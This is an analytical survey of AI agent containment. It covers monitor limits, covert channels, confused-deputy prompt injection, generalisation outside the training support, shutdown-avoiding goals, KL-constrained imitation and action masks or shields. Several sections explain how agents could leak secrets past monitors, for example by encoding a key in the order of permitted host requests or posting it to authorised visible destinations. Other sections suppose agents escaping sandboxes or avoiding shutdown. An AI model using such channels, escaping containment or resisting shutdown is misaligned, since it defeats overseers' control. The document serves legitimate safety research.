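The document-retrieval agent kept a list of the documents it had read, and an allowlist was supposed to limit them. The template for safety rules had a field for tool calls but none for documents. When the language model could see the code, it left the tool-call field empty. The rule "every tool call is on the allowlist" was then true only because there were no tool calls, so the proof placed no limit on documents. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three automatic checks on the quality of the specification. Without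 access to the code, the model used the tool-call field to stand for documents, so the rule limited them to the allowlist as intended.

The model can also give the actions the wrong type. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes a payment filter called ScopeGate. An early version blocked any payment whose amount was greater than a ceiling. It let through a payment of NaN ("not a number"), a special value in computer arithmetic, because any check of whether NaN is greater than a number comes out false. A suite of 48 hostile inputs exposed the bug. A havoc proof would have exposed it too, but only if the model of the filter included NaN. If the model treated amounts as real numbers, the proof would succeed despite the bug.

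### Rules that no monitor can enforce

Run-time checks cannot enforce some rules, even correctly written ones. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out the limits of a monitor that observes only the steps a program takes and can stop the program before a forbidden step.

Such a monitor has to judge each run by itself, since it can't see what the program would have done in other circumstances. It has to stop a run as soon as the steps so far break the rule, because the program might end before later steps put things right. And it has to catch every bad run after finitely many steps. Rules that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which forbid some identifiable bad event. Let σ be a run, σ[..i] its first i steps, and Γ the set of runs that obey the rule. Γ is a safety property if

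*whenever σ ∉ Γ, there is an i such that σ[..i] followed by any continuation τ is also outside Γ.*

"Contact only hosts in H" is a safety property, because once the program contacts another host, nothing can undo the violation. "The agent eventually finishes the repair" isn't one, because any unfinished run might still finish. Some safety properties can't be enforced either. For example, a monitor that can stop the program can't guarantee that no user waits more than an hour for a file, because the user keeps waiting after the program stops.

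The most important rule outside the class is that certain information, such as customer data, must not influence what leaves the sandbox. Whether a request reveals anything about the data depends on whether the agent would have sent the same request if the data had been different. The monitor can't make that comparison because it observes only one run.

A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider's example is a machine with two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and then rejects every attempt to send a message. This prevents the leak if the monitor recognises every way of reading a file and sending a message, which is again the effect exclusivity condition. It also makes the billing agent nearly useless, because the agent has to read the source code before it knows which package to install.

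Moon and Varshney's rules are conditions on single steps, so they all belong to Schneider's class. Their method gives much better evidence that a monitor enforces its rule, but it doesn't expand the set of rules a monitor could enforce.

### Covert channels

Lampson had shown how hard the information rule is to enforce in practice. He imagined a customer who gives private data to a service program and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the program can encode the data in the bill it sends for its work. It can also open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects by testing whether the file is locked. Or it can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can detect the pattern by measuring its own speed. Lampson called a path like the last one a *covert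 channel*, because nobody intended it to carry information.

The three-action framework has such a channel. If H contains eight hosts, the choice of host in each fetch conveys log₂ 8 = 3 bits to anyone who can see the order of the requests. An agent can send a 128-bit secret key in 43 requests, all of which the framework correctly permits.

Lampson's complete remedy was total isolation, in which the program calls no other program, but he considered this quite impractical. In a milder remedy he called masking, the customer dictates what the program puts into each channel. For the agent, this would mean fixing the order and timing of its requests in advance. Lampson's easiest option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. A cap of 20 requests per session limits the host-order channel to about 60 bits, so the key can no longer be leaked in one session, though it can be leaked over three.

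According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded two years later that a system can close the stored-file and billing routes with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels reduces performance unreasonably.

A covert channel needs a receiver who knows the code, so it is a poor explanation for the accidents agents have had so far. An agent that wants to copy a published fix has no use for one. The limit matters more if an attacker has planted instructions, or if a model has its own reasons to signal to another copy of itself.

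### The confused deputy

Permitted actions can together produce a forbidden effect without any hidden channel. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own system folder, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the output replaced the billing records.

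Each check was correct on its own. The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to indicate that it was making this write on the user's behalf. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names but rejected the idea, because the folder held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. He instead proposed *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file couldn't supply one for it.

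*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy in terms of R, the set of permitted pairs of party and resource. A language-model agent is a confused deputy when it uses a resource such that (user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database might get everyone's salary by asking an agent that has access.

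Agents make the problem worse because the request can come from any text they read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes one such failure. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was read-only. The second agent has valid credentials, so it makes the payment. The payment service can confirm who is calling but cannot tell that a sentence in an email caused the call.

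A typed interface doesn't prevent this by itself, because an attacker's account number has the same type as a supplier's. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three widely used toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer restrict which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the account or amount in a call is authorised.

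A havoc proof treats every action as if an attacker had chosen it, so even a deceived agent can do no more than the rule allows. If the rule allows the payment, a confused deputy can still make it, and the fault lies in the rule. Narrower rules help. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) builds a monitor around capabilities that record who may act, for what purpose, on which kinds of data and towards which destinations. An agent can delegate only part of what it holds, and cancelling a task cancels everything delegated from it. In 45 test cases with planted instructions, two open models proposed the attacker's action 42 and 44 times, and the monitor blocked it every time.

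In a separate study of 90 longer runs, the monitor cut the leakage rate from 0.844 to 0.20 and the agents still completed their tasks. Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that if a monitor of this kind ignores the content and quantity of what the agent sends, it can't prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. For example, an agent that reviews code for an unpublished vulnerability has to be able to post review comments, and if outsiders can read them, the agent can disclose the vulnerability there. Preventing that requires checking the comments' content, and deciding which comments reveal too much is far less exact than looking up a host in a list.

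### The argument from computability

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) reaches the much stronger conclusion that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The proof builds on the *halting problem*. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program T and input I, whether T eventually stops when run on I.

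No program can correctly determine, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. Suppose one could, and call it Harm(R, D). We could then write a program HaltHarm(T, I) that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then carries out an operation called HarmHumans(). HaltHarm reaches the harmful operation exactly when T stops, so applying Harm to HaltHarm would determine whether T stops on I, which no program can do in general. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as allowing a program to run if and only if it is harmless, and conclude that containment can't be computed.

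The proof is correct, but it rules out less than the title suggests because it depends on that "if and only if". A gatekeeper that stops every harmful program and some harmless ones is still possible. The simplest version refuses every program and is easy to write.

The proof also assumes that the program can run an operation that harms humans, with no check beforehand. Containment removes such operations or checks them before they run. The three-action framework doesn't have to predict what the agent will do, so the agent can be any program, even if nobody can determine whether it halts. If it runs forever without choosing an action, it has no further effect through the interface. If it chooses fetch(h), the framework looks h up in a finite list.

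Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make a related point in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no procedure can sort every possible AI into safe and unsafe, but point out that one can still build infinitely many systems from parts with proven properties. Their simplest design passes each output of a model to a "judge" function and substitutes a harmless default if the judge rejects it, much like the shields that researchers use on small agents. The design works for any model that always finishes its computation. Every agent runs its model in a loop, which can break that guarantee because the whole system may never stop. A fixed limit on the number of rounds, such as PocketFlow's verified step limit, restores the guarantee.

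Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection that restricted programs can be formally verified, as is done for train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence would have to be a fully general program with the state of the world as its input, or it couldn't help with epidemics or climate change. This is more persuasive about verifying the superintelligence itself than about verifying a boundary around it, because the framework can stay small and simple whatever the model becomes.

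The part of their argument that still holds is about the rule being enforced. A framework can decide whether a host is on a list, but nobody has managed to write "harms no one" as a condition on hosts and files. Designers can narrow the interface until the remaining effects look harmless, but this makes the agent less useful. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty with their design is defining the judge. Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness and manipulation out of their design because an honest message and a manipulative one can be the same type of action, sent to the same permitted recipient.

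## Why training leaves behaviour outside its support open

A formal proof can limit what an agent does through a checked interface, but not what it does after a redirect or kernel flaw lets it bypass that interface. The agent's policy then determines the outcome. If the boundary held throughout training, the training data contains no examples from beyond it, so what the agent does there depends on how its policy generalises.

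Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, give a formal version for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded attempts. (OOD means "out of distribution".) Let d_D(s) be the probability of state s in the records, and d_π(s) its probability when the trained policy π runs in the real environment. The problem exists whenever some state has

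*d_π(s) > 0 and d_D(s) = 0.*

Standard algorithms don't train the policy in states missing from the training records, and a mistake in one of these states can take the agent further from anything recorded. An agent can reach such a state by taking an unfamiliar action, by chance, or because of an outside disturbance. For the billing agent, these might be an unusual command, a random fault and an administrator's mistake.

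Using an open path falls inside the training support only if an agent takes that path during training. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their surroundings, points out that coverage depends on the actions the agent selects as well as the environments it meets, so a connection that was open in training but that no agent tried would also count as a gap.

### A model with two weights

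A model small enough to solve by hand shows how this works. Suppose it scores a single action, sending a network request, by the formula

*y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.*

The input x₁ is 1 if the task needs a package and 0 otherwise. The input x₂ is 1 if there is an open path to the internet and 0 otherwise. In training, x₂ is always 0 and the correct score is x₁. If a path were open, the developer would want the agent to stop and report it, so the correct score would be 0 even for a task that needs a package.

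Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight a little at a time to reduce the error. With squared error, a correct score t and a step size η, the change to w₂ is

*w₂ ← w₂ − 2η(y − t)x₂.*

Training brings w₁ to 1 but leaves w₂ at its starting value, because x₂ is 0 in every example and so every change to w₂ is zero. If that starting value was 0.3, the model gives a score of 1.3 when the task needs a package and the path is open. Models with w₂ = −1 and w₂ = 3 would also fit every training example perfectly, but in this case the first would give 0, as the developer wants, and the second would give 4.

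Giving some training examples more weight doesn't determine w₂, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. Adding a single example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and a correct score of 0 fixes w₂ at −1, since the other examples already fix w₁ at 1.

The developer can also settle w₂ without new data. *Weight decay*, a common technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero, takes w₂ to 0 and leaves w₁ close to 1 if the pull is weak. The open path then has no effect on the score, and the agent sends its request as usual. Tying the weights, which means requiring w₁ = w₂, sets w₂ to 1 and makes the score 2. Both values of w₂ are wrong here, though 0 would have been right if the developer had wanted the agent to ignore the open path.

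Something similar happens in larger models. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) analyses what happens when developers train a model on broad data and then fine-tune it for a task. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal features only in the directions that the new data span. The resulting mixture of changed and unchanged features can make the model do badly on unfamiliar inputs even when its error on familiar ones is low.

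### Watanabe's off-support argument

Watanabe treats two settings of a model's weights as equivalent on the support if they give the same outputs on every input that the training distribution can produce, ignoring inputs of probability zero. His central proposition is that when a yes-or-no statement about the model's behaviour, such as "the agent escapes its sandbox", depends on behaviour outside the support, it can be true for one setting and false for an equivalent one.

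Reweighting the training data therefore can't separate models that behave identically on its support. A developer may repeat rare examples or change their proportion, but the set of possible inputs stays the same, and so do the groups of equivalent models. Only inputs from outside the support can distinguish models within a group.

Watanabe also gives a formula for how much room this leaves. Let d be the number of weights. A *Jacobian* is a table of how much each output changes when one adjusts each weight slightly, and its rank is the number of independent directions of change that show up in the outputs. Let J_S be the table for inputs in the support S, and J_X the table for a larger set X of all the inputs one cares about. Then

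*d − rank J_S = (d − rank J_X) + (rank J_X − rank J_S).*

The left side counts the independent directions in which the weights can move without affecting any output in training. Of these, d − rank J_X are harmless because they affect no output anywhere. The remaining rank J_X − rank J_S directions leave outputs in training unchanged but alter behaviour elsewhere. Watanabe calls this *off-support freedom*.

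The two-weight model has d = 2. Training inputs reveal only w₁, so rank J_S = 1, while an open path reveals w₂ as well, so rank J_X = 2, and the formula gives 1 = 0 + 1. If we write w₁ as a product of two weights, a and b, then doubling a and halving b changes no output. This adds one harmless direction, so the formula gives 2 = 1 + 1. If w₁ and w₂ are tied, there is only one weight, so both ranks are 1 and off-support freedom is zero.

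The ranks describe only small changes around one setting of the weights, so a zero does not prove safety. For example, the model y = w²x₁ + wx₂, again trained with x₂ = 0 and a correct score of x₁, fits perfectly with either w = 1 or w = −1. But when x₁ = x₂ = 1, these weights give scores of 2 and 0. Both ranks are 1, so the formula gives zero off-support freedom even though the two fits differ on the open path.

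With a language model, choosing X is also a problem. X is a set of situations outside training, and a developer who could list all the ones that matter could train on them instead. Watanabe accepts that his formula doesn't identify these situations.

### How much the argument establishes

Watanabe's paper is a single-author preprint. Its central proposition is close to a definition, because the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions that the safety statement depends on behaviour outside the support and that the model can vary there. He also wrote some Lean proofs about checking small networks, but reports that Lean, a program that verifies proofs, had not yet checked them because his sandbox's network allowlist did not include the server he needed.

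His claim that reweighting is "provably ineffective" on the safety statement is too strong. Reweighting can't separate two equivalent models, but it can move training from one group of equivalent models to another. When a model can't fit all its examples perfectly, the weighting affects how training trades off errors between them. With tied weights, any resulting change in w₁ also changes the score for an open path. So reweighting can alter behaviour outside the support, but the developer can't tell from the data whether the change is an improvement.

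*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) counts the rules that fit a set of observations. If there are n possible situations and k possible responses, and training fixes the response in m of the situations, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit. In any situation outside training, each response occurs in an equal share of those rules. For example, if an agent can either respect or cross a boundary in each of ten situations, and training fixes its response in seven, eight rules fit. Four of them cross the boundary in any given new situation. This count does not imply that behaviour outside the support is arbitrary.

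The count would imply a 50% chance of crossing only if all the fitting rules were equally likely, and a learner that treated them that way would never beat chance on anything new. In one of Ebtekar and colleagues' examples, a rule on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit, yet most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. Any learner that generalises has to start with a preference for some rules over others, called an *inductive bias*. This bias can't ultimately come from past experience, because the same count applies to learning which preferences work.

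*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often settle towards a constant, close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. This behaviour is more orderly than many researchers expected, but it can still be harmful. If a coding agent fell back on its most common habit when it found an open connection, it might keep trying commands until the tests passed.

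A bias towards simple rules could make an agent more or less safe outside the conditions it was trained in. Ebtekar and colleagues coin the word "saferous" for responses that are safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E holds throughout training and fails afterwards, the training is equally consistent with learning to be safe and learning to be saferous. A bias towards short descriptions would seem to favour "safe", because "saferous" has to mention E. But "make the tests pass" is also shorter than "make the tests pass without leaving the sandbox", and both rules produce the same training record while the sandbox is closed.

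### Whether priors have any leverage

In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* is the weight given to each possible model before seeing the data. Watanabe states in a proof sketch that only the prior can favour one equivalent model over another. This appears to conflict with his claim elsewhere in the paper that trying to build safety in through the prior has "poor leverage".

He supports the second with singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics about models in which many weight settings fit equally well. In this theory, smooth changes to the prior stop mattering, to a first approximation, as the data grow. But this result concerns how well the model predicts data from q. Two equivalent models assign the same probability to all such data, so if the prior favours one by two to one, that ratio is unchanged after a billion examples. In the two-weight model trained without weight decay, the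 starting value of w₂, which plays the role of a prior, alone determines which of the equivalent models training produces.

Watanabe's better argument is that developers have little control over the prior. Nobody knows how to turn "does not escape" into a preference over billions of weights. Developers can set the amount of weight decay or choose an architecture, but neither has a known connection to sandbox escape. He makes an exception for rules that already have a simple form in the weights, such as a symmetry expressed through tied weights. He also calls the data distribution the strongest prior that developers can control. For an agent, that would include the pretraining text, since reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained weights.

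So the two claims are compatible if "leverage" means the developer's control and not the prior's influence. The prior may well determine what an agent does with an open path, while developers have only crude control over the prior. The theory doesn't settle how crude that control is, but experiments can measure it.

### Adding situations to the training data

The other remedy is to extend the support. Mao and colleagues add small random changes to the recorded states and train the policy to return from them to familiar states with good prospects. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains groups of moving agents behind a filter that prevents collisions. With the filter in place, the agents rarely get into dangerous positions, so the method invents some, such as two agents close together and heading for each other, and trains the policy to copy the filter's correction.

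Both methods require knowing what the missing situations look like. A designer can describe a near-collision, and the filter supplies the right response to it. But small random changes to a file system are unlikely to produce a realistic kernel flaw, and no filter can supply the right response for a coding agent that finds one. Training on one kind of open path also may not cover another. If the two-weight model had a third input for a different path, the example with x₂ = 1 would leave that input's weight at its initial value. Watanabe calls the required extension a moving target because the situations that matter change as the model changes.

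Learned safety checks can have the same gap as the policies they supervise. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic (a model that estimates how safe an action is) trained only on data from a cautious policy. After deployment, it has to evaluate actions from a different policy, which were probably absent from its training data.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training agents with prohibitions that no benefit can outweigh, partly to protect against the "simulation gap", the unavoidable difference between a training sandbox and the world. Such a prohibition would stop an agent from trading safety for reward. But the agent would still have to recognise the forbidden act in a situation it had not trained on, so the prohibition itself would have to generalise.

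### Goals that fit the training record

The same argument can be made about goals instead of weights. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that training gives an agent a goal, and represent that goal as a reward for each state. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every goal for which the agent's actions in training were the best available. In the video game CoinRun, if the coin is always at the end of the level during training, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" belong to the set.

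The agent then faces a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Training places no limit on the rewards that a goal gives to states the agent never visited. Suppose that a goal favours shutting down, and that by carrying on the agent could reach n states that it can return to indefinitely. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states produces a goal that fits the training record just as well but favours carrying on, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly but shut down only once. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when there are nine such states.

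A similar argument might apply to an open path, with "stop and report" in place of shutdown. But the calculation relies on the assumption that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the set. Ebtekar and colleagues' count relies on the same assumption about rules, and it is no more plausible for goals, because learning methods favour some goals over others.

The result also assumes that the agent can't return to any state it encountered in training. But an agent that finds an open connection can usually go back to repairing the bug. Treating every later state as new, because the connection stays open, would satisfy the assumption, but it would also imply that training has no bearing on whether the agent goes on repairing the bug, which is hard to believe. Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifying assumptions and call for work that relaxes them. They show that a great many undesirable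 goals are consistent with good behaviour in training, but not how often training produces such a goal.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

If developers can't train an agent for every situation, they might at least keep it close to a policy they trust. Many developers of language models do this during reinforcement learning. They start from a base policy π₀, usually a model that has learned to predict human text, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the trained policy π departs from it. The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

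*KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)),*

where the sum runs over possible outputs x. It is large when π often does things that π₀ rarely does, and infinite if π ever does something to which π₀ gives probability zero.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under such a penalty is the base policy reweighted by the reward:

*π\*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/λ),*

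where r(x) is the reward and λ the strength of the penalty. The base policy acts as a prior. An action to which it gives probability zero remains impossible, but one that is merely rare can become common if the reward is high enough. With λ = 1, a base probability of one in a million rises to about even odds if the action earns 14 more reward than the alternatives.

A base policy learned from data seldom gives an action a probability of exactly zero. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) notes that even a policy fitted only to safe records is not strictly guaranteed to stay within them, because the fitting can leave some probability on states outside them. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) base their case against limiting an agent's divergence from a learned base policy on this problem. Suppose a trusted person never deletes the logs, but a model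 that imitates the person gives deletion a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person.

Their main theorem is about how an ideal Bayesian imitator handles new situations. The imitator weighs every computable hypothesis about how the person acts and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the first reply from a forbidden server. Each hypothesis ν about the person has a counterpart ν′ that acts like ν until E happens and then does whatever earns the most reward. The two make identical predictions before E, so no observation up to that point can favour ν over ν′. They are equivalent models like Watanabe's.

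If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits of program, ν′ keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the weight of ν. An agent can then follow the reward-seeking behaviour after E for the rest of its life with a total divergence of roughly Δ bits. For Δ = 20, the surviving weight is about one in a million, and the total divergence is about 14 *nats* (units based on the natural logarithm). Observing the person for longer barely helps. It leaves fewer events that would be new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

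Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was another model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. They capped the agent's divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With the larger budget, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came at the start, because Mixtral readily predicts more silence once silence has begun. A language model acting as judge preferred the unmodified Mixtral's conversations 88.7% of the time.

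This is good evidence that a small total divergence can allow a large change in behaviour. It is weaker evidence about new situations, because the conversation contained no unprecedented event. The theorem shows only that a harmful policy exists within the limit, not that training would find it, and no real system carries out ideal Bayesian imitation. But for a real agent with an open connection, the base policy may be even less protective than in the theorem. Its training text includes break-ins as well as fault reports, so using the connection might not be a rare action.

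Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the person assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, an agent kept within a set distance of this imitator also stays within that distance of the person. In an unfamiliar situation the hypotheses disagree, so the agent asks for help instead of guessing. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

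### An agent in a sealed room

An earlier design is meant to remove the agent's reason to cross the boundary. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. The computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps get a reward of zero. BoMAI is myopic because it picks actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then that reward is fixed, so power over the outside world would not help it get more.

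Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument. BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise, and one world-model might represent the reward as the number the operator types, while another might represent it as the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models predict past rewards equally well. But under the second, BoMAI could have a reason to trick the operator into starting some process outside the room that later changes the stored number. A sealed room and a short horizon don't rule this out, because the risk depends on what the agent believes about an event that has never happened.

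Their solution is a prior that favours world-models that need less memory during an episode. They split each world-model's computation into a phase during the episode and a phase between episodes, and limit the memory it can use during the episode to ℓ cells. The model's prior weight is proportional to b^ℓ, where b is between 0 and 1. If b is 0.01, each extra cell divides the weight by 100. A model in which rewards depend on outside events must simulate those events during the episode, which should take more memory than simulating the room alone.

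Cohen and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that every sufficiently accurate world-model of the harmful kind needs more memory than a perfectly accurate harmless one. Given this assumption, they prove that as b approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless world-models approaches 1. In support of the assumption, they found that among better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, memory use increased with the size of the environment. They present this as a proof of concept, and the evidence is quite indirect.

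The guarantee also holds only in the long run. Cohen and colleagues have informal reasons to expect BoMAI to be safe earlier, but no proof, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to run. Still, BoMAI is a counterexample to the claim that priors have little influence, because the designer of a fully specified theoretical agent can choose a prior that selects among models that fit the data equally well. Developers of language-model agents have no comparable way to penalise one explanation of the reward more than another.

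### Three routes to harm

The importance of behaviour outside the support depends on how harm occurs. Some harm requires only permitted actions, so closing gaps in the boundary does not prevent it. The upload from Claude Cowork, for example, went to an approved server. In such cases, training may even have covered the individual actions but not their combination or purpose.

In other cases, the agent finds a path through its own search. An agent that tests every service it can reach may find a flaw that no ordinary task would involve, as OpenAI's agents did with a package proxy in July 2026. The flaw is unfamiliar, but the searching may be well within the training support. Watanabe argues that rewarding only the final result teaches an agent to look for any route to it, and that this skill transfers to new tasks. An agent can practise it on broken installers and missing files throughout training,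 then apply it to a containment boundary.

Finally, a misconfiguration may already have left a path out of the sandbox open, and the agent may come across it while working. Whether this causes harm depends on what the agent does next. It might report the fault, ignore it, or use the connection to copy an answer.

For paths that are open by accident, a simple calculation shows how the boundary and the policy combine. Let N be the number of runs, p the chance that a run has an open path, and m the chance that the agent misuses it. The expected number of misuses is

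*N × p × m.*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are a million runs and a path is open in 1 of every 10,000, or 100 runs. If agents misuse the path in 25% of those runs, there are 25 misuses. If training cuts that rate to 1%, there is one misuse. Cutting the rate of open paths to 1 in 250,000 would also reduce the misuses to one, without changing the agent. If permitted actions cause harm in 1 of every 100,000 runs, they add ten incidents that neither improvement would prevent.

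Multiplying p by m assumes that the chance of an open path is independent of the agent's readiness to misuse it. Search breaks this assumption, because an agent determined to get its answer finds more paths and is more likely to misuse them. Suppose that in 1% of the million runs the agent searches determinedly, finds a path 1 time in 100, and misuses 90% of the paths it finds. In the other runs, it finds a path 1 time in 10,000 and misuses 1% of them. The determined searches then produce 90 misuses, and the other runs produce about one.

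The agents most likely to misuse an open path are also the ones that find it, so multiplying their average misuse rate by the number of runs that reach a path underestimates misuse. Testing the same agents by giving each of them an open path would show an average misuse rate of about 1.9%, and a sandbox audit would show that agents reached a path in 199 of the million runs. Both measurements would be correct, but multiplying them gives about four misuses, when the actual number is 91.

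Runs may not be independent either. If all million use the same package proxy, a flaw in it opens a path for all of them. A 1 in 10,000 chance of such a flaw, with a misuse rate of 25%, still gives an expected 25 misuses. But this average combines a small chance of 250,000 misuses with a large chance of none, so a long record without incidents would be weak evidence that the agents are safe.

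## Experiments with small agents trained under restrictions

The harm from an open path depends partly on how often agents misuse it. Theory doesn't provide this rate, but researchers can measure it in small agents. They train a network to play a simple game or cross a grid while something outside the network blocks certain actions, then remove the block and record what the network does. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2022. Many had little to do with containing AI, and some were meant only to save training time.

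### Action masks

A game-playing network usually gives each possible action a score, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

*π(a) = exp(l_a) / Σ exp(l_b),*

where the sum runs over all actions b. An *action mask* replaces the logit of every forbidden action with a huge negative number, which makes the action's probability practically zero.

Policy-gradient training, a common kind of reinforcement learning, adjusts the logits to make rewarded actions more likely. With the mask on, the log-probability of an allowed action is

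*log π(a) = l_a − log Σ exp(l_b),*

where the sum now covers only the allowed actions. A forbidden action's logit doesn't appear in this formula, so its gradient is zero and training leaves it alone. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four actions whose logits are all 1. If the agent picks the first action and earns a reward of 1, the gradient is 0.75 for that action and −0.25 for each of the others. If a mask forbids the third action, the four gradients become 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33.

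Suppose training ends with logits of 2 and 1 for two allowed actions, while a masked action still has its starting logit of 1.5. With the mask on, the agent picks the better allowed action about 73% of the time and never picks the masked one. Without the mask, it picks the masked action about 31% of the time. Nothing in training favoured 31% over 3% or 90%. (In a real network the logits share weights, so training on the allowed actions can also shift the masked logit, but only as a side effect.)

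Huang and Ontañón tested this in μRTS, a stripped-down strategy game in which the agent sends a worker to gather resources. On each turn, the agent chooses a square of the map and gives an order to the unit there. Usually only two squares hold a unit that it can command, and the mask rules out the rest. They trained agents with the mask, then ran them without it. They also trained other agents with no mask but a small penalty for each invalid choice. The average scores over four training runs were:

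| Map size | Mask on | Mask removed | Best result with a penalty instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 0.5 |

On the largest map, the agents without their mask made about 150 invalid choices per game of at most 200 turns. This is still far better than chance, since a random choice of square would be valid only about once in 300 turns. The agents probably do better because the mask allows a square only when the worker is standing there, and the worker moves. Training therefore adjusts the scores of many squares, and the network can learn to prefer squares with units on them. It has no such chance to learn about an action that the mask forbids in every situation.

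The penalised agents had the opposite problem. With a penalty of 0.1, they made almost no invalid choices by the end of training on the three larger maps, but they also gathered almost nothing because they had learned very little about the task. The mask let agents learn the task, which helps explain why developers prefer it, but it did not teach them to avoid invalid choices. In μRTS an invalid choice only wastes a turn, so this does little harm once the mask is removed. It would matter more if a forbidden action did real damage.

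Huang and Ontañón also tried a variant that applies the mask when the agent picks an action but ignores it when computing the gradient. In their four-action example, this makes the forbidden action's gradient −0.25 instead of zero, so each success with an allowed action also makes the forbidden one less likely. The variant scored well, but the policy changed much more at each update, which could make training unstable on harder tasks. Agents trained this way might be safer without their mask, but Huang and Ontañón removed the mask only from agents trained with ordinary masking.

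### Shields

In a game, the rules determine which actions to mask. For a robot or an industrial controller, someone has to work out which actions are dangerous, and a dangerous action may come several steps before anything goes wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) automates this work with a *shield*, a program computed in advance from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment.

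Their method treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment. A game state g records where things stand under both the safety rule and the model. On each turn the environment produces an observation l, the agent chooses an action a, and the game moves to a new state δ(g, l, a). The method finds the set W of states from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does within the model. The shield then allows exactly the actions

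*{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.*

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Up to 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres while nothing flows out. Without the shield, an agent learning by trial and error would discover this limit only by overflowing the tank.

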